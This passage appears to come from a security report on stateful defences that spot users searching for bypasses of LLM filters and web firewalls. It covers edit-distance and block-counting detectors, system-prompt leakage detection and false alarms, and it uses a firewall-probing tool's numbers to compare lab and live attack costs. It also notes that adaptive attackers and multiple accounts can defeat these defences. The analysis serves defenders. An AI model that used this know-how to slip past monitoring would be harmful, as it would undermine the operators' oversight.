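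Defenders can look for signs that someone is searching for a bypass. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests measuring the edit distance between prompts in a session, because a long series of nearly identical prompts may be a search. It also recommends watching for users who repeatedly come close to their request limit without exceeding it. A simpler method is to count consecutive blocks. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a tutoring system that makes a student wait after too many blocks in a row and flags sessions for review if messages arrive too quickly.

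*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) goes further and blocks the session. Its detector links related prompts from one user and scores the group as well as each prompt. The natural measure of such a defence is how many prompts a user can send before it reacts, which testing prompts separately cannot show. The tutoring system's developers acknowledge that their fixed test set did not measure the effect of counting blocks, and they plan to measure it in live sessions.

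These defences also raise false alarms. Early stateful defences protected image classifiers, where only attackers tended to send many similar inputs. But chatbot users often rephrase a question when the first answer is poor, and thousands of students may ask about the same homework. A stateful filter must therefore check whether a group of similar prompts is harmful. It also needs to compare prompts across accounts, because one attacker may use several. The study of clustering-based defences found that an attacker who adapts can still defeat the design it examined.

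### Why a laboratory search may not work on a live service

Researchers who test firewalls usually remove defences against repeated probing. Wu and colleagues chose only firewalls whose flood protection they could switch off, because it would have made testing inefficient. Amouei and colleagues allowed RAT 30,000 requests to firewalls on their own machines, where a blocked request had no consequences.

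The corpus contained about 169 SQL payloads that could get past ModSecurity in a web address. Even if RAT had found them all, the firewall would have blocked at least 99.4% of the 30,000 requests. If a live service made each user wait ten minutes after five consecutive blocks, RAT would trigger at least 5,800 waits, totaling about 40 days. A service that suspended the account after the first few waits would end the search within an hour or so, unless the attacker had other accounts.

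The same waiting rule would do much less to prevent a single bypass. RAT needed an average of 142 blocked attempts to find its first one on that firewall, which would mean 28 waits totaling less than five hours. An owner can therefore reasonably use laboratory queries without waits to find holes in a filter, but the number of bypasses found this way is a poor estimate of how many an outsider could find on the live service.
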